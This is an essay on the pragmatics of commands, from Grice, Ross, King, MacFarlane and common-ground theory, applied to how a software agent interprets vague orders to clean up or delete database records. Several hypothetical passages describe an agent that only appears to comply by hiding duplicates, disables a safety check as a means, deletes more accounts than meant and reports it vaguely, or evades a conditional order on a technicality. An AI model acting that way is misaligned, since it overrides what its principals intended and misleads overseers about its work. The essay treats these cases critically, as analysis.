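| Relation | Orders what serves the purpose in hand | Does what this stage calls for: a cook who is still mixing ingredients does not want an oven cloth |
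| Manner | Chooses words that the agent will take in only one way | Makes clear what it is doing, and does it reasonably quickly |

If the speaker meant D, an agent that carries out I does more than is required, like the helper in Grice's example who hands over six screws when four are needed. An agent that hides the duplicates from the search page without removing them only appears to comply, like the helper who hands over salt when sugar is needed.

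Hearers also use these assumptions to work out what a speaker conveys without saying it, which Grice calls conversational implicature. For example, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the passer-by implicates that it is open, or at least may be. Hearers usually grasp an implicature at once, but Grice counts it as conversational only if they could also reach it by argument.

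### Why "clean up" does not mean "empty"

An empty database has no duplicates, no inactive accounts and no badly formatted phone numbers, so in one sense it is perfectly clean. Hardly any human hearer would take the command that way. Following Grice's pattern, the argument against doing so goes like this:

1. The speaker has said "Clean up the customer database", and nothing suggests that they are joking or unwilling to cooperate.
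2. The company uses the database to bill its customers and write to them. Nobody can do either with an empty database, so someone who wants it cleaned up evidently wants to go on using it.
3. A speaker who wanted every record gone could have said "Empty the customer database", which is just as short and much clearer. Manner favours those words. Quantity does too, because an agent would need to know that the speaker wanted to lose 10,000 records.
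4. The speaker can expect the agent to see all this and has done nothing to stop it from drawing the obvious conclusion.
5. The agent may therefore conclude that the speaker means it to leave a working database with the customers still in it.

The argument from purpose and the argument from wording support each other. If the company were about to close, the speaker might no longer need the records, but we would still expect them to say "empty" or "wipe". If the speaker chooses words carelessly, the purpose of the database still counts against emptying it.

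Neither argument gives much reason to prefer D, I or F over the others, since the database remains useful after any of them and the speaker could have named any of them in a few words. When several explanations would make sense of an utterance, Grice takes the implicature to be that one or another of them holds. If the list is open-ended, the implicature is indeterminate. Here the speaker conveys roughly that the agent should put the database in better order by D, I, F or something similar.

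Grice's maxim of Quantity gives a slight reason to doubt I. A speaker has more reason to mention deleting 1,500 accounts than reformatting some phone numbers, so the speaker's silence is stronger evidence against I than against F. But this assumes the speaker knew the inactive accounts existed.

### Cancellation

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. The passer-by could have added "but I don't know whether it's open." A speaker can also say "Clean up the customer database, and yes, I mean everything. We close on Friday and have to hand back an empty server." The agent may no longer infer that the customer records should stay. By contrast, nobody can comply with "Delete record 17 and leave it in the database", because removing the record is part of what "delete" means.

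Context can also cancel an implicature. Programmers often empty a test database after each round of tests, so a colleague told to "clean up the test database" knows to empty it.

The cancelling words may need interpretation too. Without the remark about Friday, "everything" could mean every table in the database, not every record. The "and yes" suggests the speaker expected the agent to hesitate, and an agent is more likely to hesitate over wiping the records than over tidying one more table. This supports reading the words as a cancellation, but not conclusively.

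### Does silence about means permit every means?

"Delete the 400 exact duplicates" doesn't specify how to delete them. In 1941, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published a puzzle that shows why an agent cannot assume that whatever the speaker left out is permitted.

"You will post the letter" logically implies "You will post the letter or burn it", since an "or" statement is true whenever either half is true. If commands followed the same logic, "Post the letter" would imply "Post the letter or burn it". A servant who burned the letter could then claim to have done something the speaker had commanded. Almost everyone finds this absurd, but philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong.

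One response accepts the inference and uses Grice's maxim of Quantity to explain why it sounds bad. A speaker who wants the letter posted but says "Post it or burn it" says less than they could and misleads the servant into thinking that burning it is acceptable. On this account, the weaker command follows from the original, but the original command is still in force, so a servant who burns the letter has disobeyed.

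In *A logical account of free choice imperatives*, Aloni and Ciardelli instead revise the logic, treating a command as a partial specification of a set of options. "Post it" does not imply "Post it or burn it", because only the latter presents burning as an option.

*Imperative inference and practical rationality* (Harris 2021) develops Grice's idea that speakers use commands to produce intentions. Harris proposes that an argument containing commands seems valid when it would be irrational to have the beliefs and intentions its premises call for without also having those its conclusion calls for. Someone who intends to post a letter doesn't need to keep open the option of burning it, and has already ruled that option out.

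*Free choice and other reasons for disjunctions* argues that commands like "post it or burn it" don't always give the hearer a choice, though these accounts mostly assume they do. Sometimes the speaker uses "or" to mark a distinction that they may be unable to spell out. For example, an agent told to "delete the record or archive it, depending on what the contract requires" has to read the contract to find out which to do.

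Under all of these explanations, an order to post a letter does not permit anyone to burn it. Likewise, an order to delete the duplicates does not permit an agent that cannot delete them to hide them from the mailing program instead, because the speaker never offered that alternative.

But Ross's paradox doesn't settle whether a command covers the means of carrying it out, because burning a letter is not a way of posting it, whereas switching off a safety check might be a way of deleting the duplicates. Harris's account helps more, because he also explains why "Buy me a drink" can lead to "Go to the bar". It is irrational to intend an end without intending a step you believe is necessary for it. A command to delete records therefore also covers whatever the agent must do to delete them, such as connecting to the database.

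This principle doesn't require the agent to switch off the safety check, even if that is the only way to delete the duplicates. It only rules out a combination of attitudes, so the agent can avoid irrationality equally well by giving up the intention to delete, at least for now. The logic of the command doesn't show that the speaker would accept losing the check.

The speaker's silence does not implicate permission either. On Grice's account, a speaker implicates something only if the hearer has to suppose that the speaker thinks it in order to make sense of the utterance. "Delete the duplicates" makes sense even if the speaker has never heard of the safety check. For the same reason, silence does not implicate a prohibition. But silence about ordinary means does leave the choice to the agent, because anyone who orders a deletion expects the agent to run some query.

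Context limits what even an explicit "whatever" allows. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot that tells someone upset about politics to do whatever makes them feel better. Taken literally, this includes bullying colleagues, but in context it covers only reasonable activities. An agent told to "do whatever it takes to get rid of the duplicates" should likewise take this to mean only reasonable methods.

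### Relevance theory and convention

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson think more general principles can replace Grice's maxims. In their relevance theory, people look for interpretations that give them a lot of information for the effort involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an empirical hypothesis about how people process utterances. Grice wanted to show how speakers and hearers could reason, using only everyday ideas about belief and intention, so the two projects may well be compatible.

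The difference matters somewhat for an agent that can delete things. Suppose the database program opens on a page headed "Inactive accounts: 1,500". The agent now reaches I with very little effort, but the heading isn't evidence of what the speaker wanted. A relevance theorist can reply that hearers also consider what the speaker could have expected them to notice. This is a fair answer, but it brings back the reasoning about speakers that Grice asked for. Because Grice requires an argument, people have something to check before the agent deletes the accounts.

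Two other critics, Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone, argued in 2015 that linguistic rules govern most, perhaps all, of what Grice explained by reasoning about speakers. Recanati, by contrast, has argued that such reasoning plays a larger part than people generally recognise. In his later work, Grice himself explained the meanings of sentences partly by rules that speakers follow implicitly.

Stone's earlier paper, *Linguistic Representation and Gricean Inference*, takes a position between the two. It keeps the idea that hearers recognise speakers' intentions, but separates what an utterance contributes, given the words and the context, from how the speaker expects the conversation to go. For example, if someone says "The man with the champagne is happy" about a man who is drinking water, the hearer can understand the remark fully and then correct it. Similarly, an agent told to delete the March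 backup when the only backup is from April can understand the command, including its false assumption, and report the problem without deleting anything.

Stone also shows how words and context work together when a term is vague. In a picture of three two-centimetre squares and one four-centimetre square, "the large square" clearly refers to the four-centimetre one. "Large" depends on a standard of size, but any standard between two and four centimetres picks out the same square. Similarly, if three backups are from this week and one is five years old, an agent can obey "Delete the old backup" without deciding exactly when a backup becomes old.

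When a speaker misuses a word, its conventional meaning differs from what the speaker intended. In database jargon, to "drop" a table is to delete it. Suppose a manager who doesn't know this tells an agent, "Drop the customer table for now", intending it to work on something else. A defender of convention may say that the manager has ordered the table's deletion by mistake, while Grice would say that the manager meant no such thing. On both accounts, the agent should leave the table alone, because "for now" is good evidence of a misunderstanding. Without such evidence, Grice would also follow the conventional meaning, since he presumes that speakers intend what their words normally convey.

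### Hidden intentions

One might object that even if the speaker's intentions determine what a command means, they don't help an agent decide what to do, because the agent can't observe them directly.

Grice replies that people judge the intentions behind words much as they judge the intentions behind other actions. When a man puts a cigarette in his mouth and then his hand in his pocket, onlookers can guess that he is reaching for a light. Speakers also reveal more than they state. Thomason, Stone and DeVault's *Enlightened Update* gives the example "I have to pick up my cat at the veterinarian", which tells a stranger that the speaker has a cat. The command "Delete last month's backup" similarly suggests that the speaker thinks there is only one.

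Another reply is that a speaker cannot mean just anything they privately want. Grice's definition requires the speaker to assume that the audience has some chance of recognising the intention. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer also required that all the intentions that make up the meaning be out in the open. Thomason and colleagues adopt a related principle for conversation, that the hearer must be able to recognise the interpretation from the form of the utterance and information that both sides take for granted. So if the speaker secretly hopes the agent will also purge the inactive accounts, that hope is not part of the command.

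These replies do not help with the speaker who explained D in an email that the agent cannot open. This speaker is hiding nothing and expects the agent to understand. On Grice's definition the speaker meant D, but nothing available to the agent shows it. Schiffer's definition requires common knowledge of the speaker's intention, so on his view the speaker did not mean D. That keeps meaning accessible to the agent, but it is odd to say that someone who knew exactly what they wanted did not mean it. Grice's description seems better here, but accepting it means conceding the objection for this case. Speakers who have no settled intention raise a separate difficulty.

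### Maxims for a speaker who cannot see what the agent sees

According to Grice, a hearer works out an implicature from the conventional meaning of the words, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, and background knowledge. He adds that all of this must be available to both parties, and that both must know or assume that it is. People who give commands to software agents often can't assume this, because they don't know which files and messages the harness has passed to the model.

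This weakens any argument that the speaker would have said something if they had meant it. A speaker who wrongly believes that the agent has read the email about duplicates will think that "Clean up the customer database" is informative enough. If the agent then reasons that a speaker who wanted only the duplicates removed would have said so, it will reject the correct reading. The argument against emptying the database is less vulnerable to this problem, because a speaker can expect the agent to know what a customer database is for without knowing anything about the harness.

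Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that Grice's maxims need refinement before they can guide conversational AI. They think the maxims have some validity in every kind of conversation and that AI systems should learn to respect them. But how to satisfy a maxim depends on the context. A school textbook may simplify more than a scientific paper should, and civility matters more in public political debate than in a laboratory report. So they propose additional ideals for particular areas, including science, democratic debate and creative work. *Language Models in Dialogue* (2024), which later proposed maxims for conversations between people and AI, also acknowledges that general rules are hard to impose because human conversation is so varied.

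Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mainly discuss what an AI system should say, whereas an agent that receives a command is the hearer. Their argument still applies, because what a speaker can leave unsaid also depends on the setting. "Clean up the database" can be enough to order a complete wipe during software testing, but not in a billing department. An agent that mistakes the live customer database for a test copy could follow Grice's reasoning correctly from there and still delete all 10,000 records.

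Adapting the maxims to each setting would not stop speakers from misjudging what information the agent has. A speaker and an agent may both know that they are working with a live customer database, but the speaker may still be wrong about whether the agent has read last week's email.

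## Commands from speakers who have not decided what they want

On Grice's account, an agent works out what a command requires by recognising the speaker's intention. But people often give commands without an intention precise enough to settle what the agent should do. The agent then can't find the answer in an email or log, because the speaker hasn't decided what they want.

Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a command of this sort in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone says "Show the children a game", and the listener teaches them to gamble with dice. The speaker protests that they didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice and ruled them out when giving the order. The protest is fair even if the speaker never thought of dice, because someone who wants children entertained doesn't normally want them taught to gamble.

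So an intention can exclude things the speaker never considered, and it can also leave the choice between the remaining options open. If the listener had taught the children snap, the speaker could not honestly have replied that they meant hide-and-seek.

Suppose an agent told to "delete the old accounts" deletes some that belong to customers who are waiting for refunds. Even if the speaker never thought about refunds, they can fairly say "I didn't mean those", because they never wanted to cheat anyone. But suppose they say the same about an account that had been idle for twenty months. If they had no view about how long an account must be idle before it counts as old, they are making a new decision and presenting it as what they meant all along.

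### The chemist's test tubes

MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, imagines a chemist and an assistant with eleven test tubes, A to K, ranging from 25 centimetres tall down to 10. He uses this example to argue against what he calls the simple model of communication, on which communication succeeds if and only if the hearer grasps the truth condition the speaker intended. For a command, the hearer would have to grasp the intended compliance conditions.

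The chemist says, "The tall test tube contains hydrofluoric acid." The assistant knows that "the tall test tube" is appropriate only if exactly one tube counts as tall, and that tube must be the tallest. So the chemist means tube A. The assistant can work this out without knowing the exact cutoff for "tall", as with Stone's large square.

Now the chemist says, "Some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid." Acid in a 22-centimetre tube would make this statement true if the cut-off for "tall" is 21 centimetres, but not if it is 24. The assistant would have to know the chemist's cut-off to grasp the truth condition, and the chemist probably doesn't have one. Yet the assistant seems to understand the remark perfectly well, which he would not if the chemist had said "snurg" instead of "tall". The simple model wrongly predicts that communication fails here.

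Communication does fail in a third case, where the chemist says "I want you to clean this test tube" without indicating which one. If she has a tube in mind, the assistant can't tell which it is, and if she doesn't, she hasn't meant anything. MacFarlane notes that an assistant who is afraid to ask might wash all the tubes, so the chemist would get what she wanted without having communicated it. Washing every tube is harmless, but an agent can't safely delete every account that the speaker might have meant.

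Epistemicists hold that vague words such as "tall" have sharp cut-offs that nobody knows. They can defend the simple model by saying that the assistant and the chemist share the word's public meaning, including its hidden cut-off. MacFarlane replies that the public meaning leaves speakers free to use "tall" with different standards on different occasions, so the assistant can't work out from it which standard the chemist is using now. He imagines a chemist who insists that "this test tube" refers to a particular tube, although she couldn't say which, and who accuses her puzzled assistant of being "some kind of verificationist".

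Another attempt to give the command a definite meaning borrows an idea from Robert Stalnaker. Perhaps the speaker means "the accounts past the cut-off that applies here, whatever it is". This works if both parties take for granted that there is a cut-off, as they would in a company with a written rule on when accounts expire. In an office with no rule, "whatever it is" refers to nothing.

### King's rule for a range of candidates

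The chemist's second statement is also a case of what King calls felicitous underspecification, as is his remark about the surfers. In the 3:16 interview *Jeffrey King and Felicitous Underspecifications*, he explains that the speaker rules out everything outside a range of candidates and is indifferent among those within it. A reasonable, attentive hearer who knows what the parties take for granted must also be able to recognise the range. When King came out of the ocean one spring and told his wife that the water was cold, he didn't have an exact degree of coldness in mind or need one.

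King also proposes a rule for what the hearers should take for granted afterwards. In his example, Perez owns one car and leases another. Someone asks how Cindy got to her interview, and the answer is "by borrowing Perez's car". The candidate meanings are that she borrowed the car he owns and that she borrowed the car he leases, which the hearers can combine as "both" or "one or the other". They adopt the weakest combination that helps to answer the question under discussion, respects Grice's maxims and fits what they already accept, unless a stronger one would answer the question better. Here they conclude that Cindy borrowed one car or the other, which is all they wanted to know. If every candidate would add the same information, the hearers can adopt any of them, which King calls a "doesn't-matter" update.

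He designed the rule for statements, but it extends to orders fairly easily. Suppose a speaker says "Delete the old accounts" with no cut-off in mind, but would find a cut-off under one year or over three years absurd. The customer database has 1,500 accounts that have been idle for at least two years, and 900 of these have been idle for at least three. Another 700 have been idle for between one and two years.

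| Cut-off | Accounts deleted | Deleted accounts that a three-year cut-off would spare |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 900 | 0 |
| Two years | 1,500 | 600 |
| One year | 2,200 | 1,300 |

Each candidate also requires the agent to leave all other accounts alone, so no agent could comply with all three. The remaining option is "one or another" of the candidates. The agent then knows that the 900 longest-idle accounts count as old and that accounts used within the past year do not, but it doesn't know whether the 1,300 in between count.

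In another company's database, every account might have been either used in the past six months or idle for more than five years. All three cut-offs would pick out the same accounts, so the speaker's indecision wouldn't affect what the agent should do. The wording and the speaker's state of mind are the same in both companies, so the agent can't tell from the command alone whether the cut-off matters. It can find out by counting the accounts that the shortest and longest cut-offs would select before it deletes any. It would not find the customers waiting for refunds this way, since a refund can be outstanding on an account that is old by any standard.

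Buchanan objects in his review that King's rule can't determine what a speaker asserted, because an interpretation can neatly answer the question under discussion without being what the speaker intended. At most, he thinks, a hearer may reasonably adopt that interpretation unless there is some special reason not to. He also asks why a speaker with fifteen candidates should be taken to intend the combination of all fifteen and not of the first twelve, and he points out that it is almost always vague which candidates are in the range. For example, a speaker who finds one year acceptable may have no settled view about eleven months, so it may be unclear how many candidates there are. The objection about assertion is less of a problem for an agent, which mainly needs to know what it can reasonably take the speaker to want. *Metasemantics, context, and felicitous underspecification*, a 2024 article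 on King's book, also challenges his reliance on speakers' intentions and the central role he gives the rule.

Speaks (2024), in *Is there such a thing as felicitous underspecification?*, doubts that we need the phenomenon to explain King's examples. He looks for other explanations and argues that some are better, though he aims more to suggest options than to prove King wrong. The disputed evidence is how easily conversation goes on. In King (2024), *Responses to Speaks, Stojnić and Szabó*, King's friend Glenn has "no qualms" about the remark on the surfers, which shows that Glenn found it acceptable but not why. In the car example, someone could say that "Perez's car" just means a car that Perez has the use of, a single meaning that covers both cars. A similar solution for "old accounts" is harder to find. "Accounts idle for a long time" also has a single meaning, but the agent would still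 have to decide about the same 1,300 accounts.

### Clouds of propositions

Several philosophers have suggested that a speaker like the chemist puts forward a "cloud" of many precise propositions (claims that can be true or false) at once. In *Seeing Through the Clouds*, MacFarlane examines three versions of this idea and asks what the hearer is supposed to do with the cloud in each.

In David Braun and Theodore Sider's version, the speaker vouches for every proposition the sentence could express. MacFarlane finds this too demanding. Suppose everyone knows that Richard is between 190 and 195 centimetres tall, and that any cut-off for "tall" from 185 to 195 is acceptable. Someone who says "Richard is tall" would then be claiming that he is 195, since only that height passes every cut-off. But the speaker doesn't have to take the statement back if Richard turns out to be 191. The demand can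 even be inconsistent. If it is unsettled whether "those guys" includes Sid, a speaker who says that those guys are the only good surfers on the beach would be committed both to Sid's being good and to his not being good. Likewise, an order to delete the old accounts and no others would require a borderline account to be both deleted and kept.

Buchanan, in *Underspecification and Communication*, describes Chet, who is preparing for a party and tells Tim, "Every beer is in the bucket." Chet might mean every beer they bought at the bodega, every beer in the apartment or every beer for the guests. He can't reasonably intend Tim to settle on exactly one of these, because his words don't give Tim enough information to identify it. On Buchanan's version of the cloud view, Tim understands Chet if he arrives at any one or more of the candidates. MacFarlane objects that Tim might settle on one candidate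 and another listener on a different one, and neither would know what they had jointly agreed to. This is a practical danger with commands. An agent told to delete old accounts might settle on one year as the cutoff, delete 2,200 accounts and report that it has deleted the old ones. The speaker, who by now is thinking of three years, could accept the report without noticing the difference.

Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies propose that when Alex says "The keys might be in the car", Billy should respond to the strongest proposition in the cloud on which he has a reasonable opinion. This is usually the proposition that nothing either of them knows rules out the keys being in the car. MacFarlane shows that the rule fails when Alex says "probably", because none of the candidates is then the strongest. The rule also fails for the three cut-offs. Deleting exactly 900 accounts doesn't amount to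 deleting exactly 1,500, or vice versa, so none of the three orders is stronger than another.

MacFarlane's deeper objection is that hearers are usually as indefinite as speakers. If Tim just says "Yep" to Chet, there may be no fact about which beers he was agreeing about. This is a good point about statements, but an agent that carries out a command can't leave the matter open as Tim can. Once the deletion has run, each account is either gone or still there, even if no one chose exactly which accounts to delete.

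### Vagueness as indecision

MacFarlane proposes that people who hesitate over a borderline case are undecided about what to do, not ignorant of a fact. He finds evidence for this in how people talk. If we know Miguel's height and he is borderline tall, "Miguel is probably tall" sounds odd, but "We could count Miguel as tall" sounds fine. When the question is factual, such as whether Miguel is taller than a certain pole, "probably" sounds fine and "we could count" sounds odd.

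To make this precise, he adapts the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theory that moral judgements partly express plans. A statement with a vague word limits the combinations of facts and plans that the parties accept. If w is a way the world might be and h is a plan that settles every choice, including where to draw the line for "tall", the content of "Richard is tall" is the set of pairs

{(w, h) : Richard's height in w ≥ the cut-off for "tall" in h}.

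The effect of saying "Richard is tall" depends on what the speaker and listener already accept. If they know that Richard is 189 centimetres tall, the speaker is proposing a cut-off for "tall" no higher than 189. If they have already agreed on a cut-off of 189, the speaker is reporting that Richard is at least that tall.

We can treat the command in the same way, with w now an outcome and c a cut-off:

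{(w, c) : in w, the agent has deleted exactly the accounts idle for at least c}.

An agent that deletes 1,500 accounts has obeyed if the cut-off is two years and disobeyed if it is three. Until someone settles the cut-off, there is no further fact about whether it obeyed. The speaker can partly settle it by example. If they point to an account idle for twenty months and say "old ones, like that", the cut-off can be at most twenty months.

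Being undecided also differs from not caring. MacFarlane contrasts someone who hasn't decided which of two toothpastes to buy with someone who has decided that either will do. A speaker who wants to free disk space and says that any old accounts will do has left the choice to the agent. Someone who hasn't thought about the cut-off hasn't delegated that choice, and might care a great deal after seeing the list. King describes the speaker as indifferent within the range, which obscures this difference. The difference matters more for orders than for remarks about surfers.

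Predicting the speaker's decision also doesn't show what the command already means. In MacFarlane's example, Mary will prefer the city if she devotes her life to the arts and the country if she devotes it to farming. She is 80 per cent likely to choose the arts. That doesn't mean there is an 80 per cent chance that she prefers the city now, because her preference depends on a choice she hasn't made. Similarly, an agent might be 80 per cent sure that the speaker would choose two years. That forecast is useful, but an agent that deletes 1,500 accounts because of it has made the decision before the speaker could.

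Buchanan argues that MacFarlane's appeal to plans handles underspecification no better than the traditional accounts of communication it was meant to replace. His objection carries over to commands. An undecided speaker has excluded some options and left others open, and a hearer can no more recover exactly which ones from a few words than recover an exact cut-off. Buchanan doubts that successful communication always involves a single thing the speaker intends to share. This seems right, and it makes the agent's task easier. An agent told to delete something only has to notice which of the open choices would change what it deletes, without reconstructing everything the speaker has left open.

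### Questions that create an intention

An agent that asks "How old is old?" may assume that the speaker knows the answer and left it out. MacFarlane imagines asking someone who has called some children tall whether they meant tall for the school, the class or the city. They would probably say they had none of these specifically in mind. Even if they choose one, he asks how confident anyone could be that they are reporting an earlier intention rather than making a new decision. Likewise, an agent that gets the reply "two years" can't tell from the reply alone whether the speaker already had that cutoff in mind or chose it when asked.

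If the speaker decides only when replying, the agent's question can influence the decision. Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I delete the accounts that have been idle for a year?" A speaker with no cut-off in mind may well say yes, and might just as readily have said yes to three years. The agent's choice of question then determines whether 1,300 accounts are deleted, though in either case the agent could truthfully say that the speaker approved the deletion. A speaker who had already settled on three years would have a reason to refuse the one-year cut-off.

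A question can also close off a choice the speaker didn't know they had. An agent that asks "How many months of inactivity?" assumes "old" refers to the time since the customer last used the account. It might refer to the time since the customer opened it, in which case the old accounts would include those of some of the company's most loyal customers. People can disagree about what to measure as well as where to draw the line. MacFarlane recounts that in 1929 the Chrysler Building's claim to be the tallest in the world depended on whether its spire counted.

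A series of questions can lead the speaker further than a single question would. In another of MacFarlane's examples, two people planning a children's party agree to buy at least 15 balloons. One then proposes at least 16. Having accepted 15, the other will struggle to find a reason to refuse 16, and then 17. Similarly, an agent that gets approval for accounts idle for 36 months, then 35, then 34, could end up with approval for accounts that the speaker would never have called old if asked about them at the start. Each approval would be genuine, but the agent should not treat the last one as a considered choice of cut-off.

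The speaker's answer still counts despite these effects, because the speaker is entitled to decide. But a decision, unlike an honest report of an intention, can be badly informed. "A year, I suppose" is a poor basis for deleting 2,200 accounts if the speaker imagined there were about fifty. The agent can reduce the risk by giving the number of accounts at several cut-offs, saying what it has measured, and allowing for an answer it hasn't listed.

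The agent may not need to ask for a number. MacFarlane thinks vague words are useful because they let people agree on what will follow from drawing a line, and on some limits to where it can go, before they agree on where to draw it. A speaker who can't say how old counts as "old" may know at once that the company must keep anyone who could still renew a subscription. If customers have up to three years to renew, this rules out any cut-off shorter than three years.

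The speaker's answer settles what the agent should do from then on, but it isn't good evidence of what the speaker meant earlier. If the agent deleted 1,500 accounts last month and the speaker now chooses a three-year cutoff that would have spared 600 of them, those 600 deletions may have been rash, but the new answer doesn't show that they went against last month's command.

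## Common ground between speaker and agent

A speaker who has decided on D can just say "Clean up the customer database" if the agent already knows that the duplicates are the problem. People leave a lot out of their commands because they rely on what they have already settled with the listener, which philosophers and linguists call common ground. This explains why the same command can be clear to a colleague but unclear to a software agent.

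### What the parties take for granted

Common ground is what the parties to a conversation take for granted and assume the others take for granted too. Stalnaker (2002) gives the standard account, tracing the term to Grice's lectures and noting that what speakers presuppose changes as they talk.

On this account, an assertion is a proposal to add something to the common ground. Let C be the set of possibilities the parties have left open. If someone asserts p and nobody objects, the new set is C ∩ p, which contains only the possibilities in C where p is true. When a manager says "The backup finished at noon", this rules out the possibilities in which there is no recent backup, and either party can then refer to "the backup" without explanation.

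Two parties can have the same information without it being common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* distinguishes the two by treating mutual information as a special kind of shared information. Suppose the harness lets the agent read last week's email about the duplicates, but the speaker doesn't know that. Both now know that duplicates bother the speaker. The email is good evidence of what the speaker wants, but the speaker can't have been relying on the agent having read it when choosing such a short command. The agent should therefore be less confident of D than if the speaker had mentioned the email.

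Two parties can also be wrong about their common ground without noticing. Sterken and Kirkpatrick, in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, imagine that John thinks Jones murdered Smith, while Mary thinks Brown did. They can talk about "the murderer of Smith" for some time while each forms beliefs about a different man. Similarly, a speaker and an agent who discuss "the old server" with different machines in mind may discover the misunderstanding only when the agent wipes one of them.

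### The score and the To-Do List

Lewis compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score determines what the players may do next. The conversational score includes the parties' shared beliefs, what they have mentioned, how precisely they are speaking and what is permissible. Unlike a baseball score, it tends to adjust so that whatever people say counts as correct play, a process Lewis called accommodation. In an example from Sterken and Kirkpatrick, Alice says she saw John at the library, and Bob replies that studying won't help him with tomorrow's exam. Bob's assumption that John was there to study enters the score and stays there until Alice explains that John was reading a novel.

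Accommodation saves time, but an agent can't safely accommodate everything. If a speaker with authority over the database says "You may delete the inactive accounts, as we agreed", the agent has permission now, even if it has no record of the agreement, because the speaker can grant permission by talking as if it already existed. If the speaker says "Delete the inactive accounts, since we've exported them", the agent should first check that the export exists, because the speaker could be mistaken and saying so doesn't create the files.

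The linguist Paul Portner proposed that commands change a separate part of the score. Each participant has a To-Do List, and a command adds its content to the addressee's list, as Charlow describes the proposal in *Restricting and embedding imperatives*. In *Coordination of unmatched clause types and dynamic look-ahead*, Lasersohn takes a similar view of sentences in general. Statements update the common ground, questions update a list of questions under discussion, and commands update To-Do Lists. "The backup finished at noon, so remove the duplicates" updates both the common ground and the addressee's To-Do List.

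Charlow objects that Portner's account works for plain commands but not for conditional ones, such as "If the temperature drops, shut the window!" It is hard to say what such a command puts on the list. If the entry is "make sure the window is shut if the temperature drops", the addressee could comply by turning up the heating. Similarly, an agent told "If an account is still inactive on Friday, delete it" could log in to all 1,500 accounts on Thursday and truthfully report on Friday that there was nothing to delete.

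Adding the command to the To-Do List doesn't help an agent choose between D, I and F either. "Clean up the customer database" becomes a single entry, which the agent could cross off after any of the three. But older entries can narrow the choice. If the speaker said last month, "Never delete an account that could still renew", and some inactive accounts could still renew, then I conflicts with that order. An agent that starts each session with an empty list will miss the conflict, while the speaker may assume the order still holds.

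### The same command in two contexts

Suppose a manager and an assistant looked through the database yesterday and agreed that duplicate records were the problem, because customers were getting two catalogues. This morning the manager says, "Clean up the customer database."

The agreement rules out F, which would leave all 400 duplicates in place. I is harder to exclude because it also removes the duplicates. But the manager and the assistant agreed that the duplicates were *the* problem, and a manager who also wanted 1,500 other records gone could not expect the assistant to guess that. So only D remains. If they had agreed only that the duplicates were *a* problem, F would still be ruled out, but the assistant would have less reason to exclude I.

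If an agent gets the same command with no history, it and the speaker can still take some things for granted, such as what a company uses a customer database for. This shared knowledge rules out emptying the database, but D, I and F all remain possible.

| What the parties have established | D | I | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The duplicates are the problem | Remains | Removed | Removed |
| The duplicates are one problem among others | Remains | Remains | Removed |
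| Nothing beyond general knowledge | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The agent can query the database and find the duplicates, the inactive accounts and the two styles of date. The results show what each reading would involve but don't rule any out, since the speaker may not know about the inactive accounts. If the agent reports what it found, those facts become common ground, and the speaker can choose a reading in a word or two.

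### How people check that they have understood each other

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people build common ground, a process he called grounding. In *Common Ground* (2025), Clark defines common ground as everything a group of people believe they share, including perceptions and assumptions, and says people need it to do anything together.

According to the theory summarised by Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, one person presents something and the other accepts, questions or corrects it. They move on when they understand each other well enough for their current purposes, a threshold called the grounding criterion. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* that this criterion varies widely. Air traffic controllers may need perfect accuracy,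 while strangers chatting in a checkout line only need to be polite.

People also try to keep their joint effort low. It often takes less work to give a rough message and let the hearer ask about it than to compose a perfect one. So a speaker can reasonably give an underspecified command, expecting the hearer to ask about anything unclear. An agent that treats such a command as the complete instruction has misunderstood what the speaker was doing.

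If the assistant answers "OK", the manager learns very little about what it has understood. If it answers "OK, I'll take out the 400 duplicates and leave the rest", a manager who meant F can object. "OK" may be enough before reformatting some phone numbers, but not before deleting 1,900 records. Even a good exchange only shows that the parties understand each other. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that people who have answered a system's questions may feel understood and check its next output less carefully, even when it contains errors.

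Seeing the work can help partners more than talking about it. Poelitz and colleagues paired each of 40 people with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to solve puzzles by text chat. One partner saw a target pattern of four pieces, and the other built it from a set of 24. In half the pairs, the partner giving directions also received snapshots of the work so far. These pairs made exact copies of the pattern significantly more often (p < 0.001). Neither group improved significantly over four puzzles, although the same four pieces recurred and human pairs in earlier research had improved at similar tasks. The experiment was small, with ten people in each combination of role and view. Still, it suggests that an agent about to delete records should show the speaker a list of them as well as describe them.

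### Measured differences between people and models

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines records of real conversations for grounding. Two of its three datasets, WildChat and Bing Chat, contain people's chats with OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. A language model labelled every turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a sample.

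| Turns | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or gives a clarification | 2% | 2% |
| User asks for or gives a clarification | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant provides more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to ask a follow-up question. These figures compare the model with the user it was talking to, and users and assistants have different jobs. In the MultiWOZ dataset, people in the assistant's role clarified just as rarely as the models did. That comparison isn't entirely fair to people, though, because MultiWOZ consists largely of requests such as hotel and train bookings, which leave less to clarify. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the datasets make direct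 comparison difficult.

The last two rows are stronger evidence of a problem because the gaps are much larger. When a request doesn't specify how much to do, a model that habitually provides extra material makes the same kind of choice as an agent that carries out I. In a chat, the result is a longer answer. We can't tell from these logs whether the habit carries over to agents that change data.

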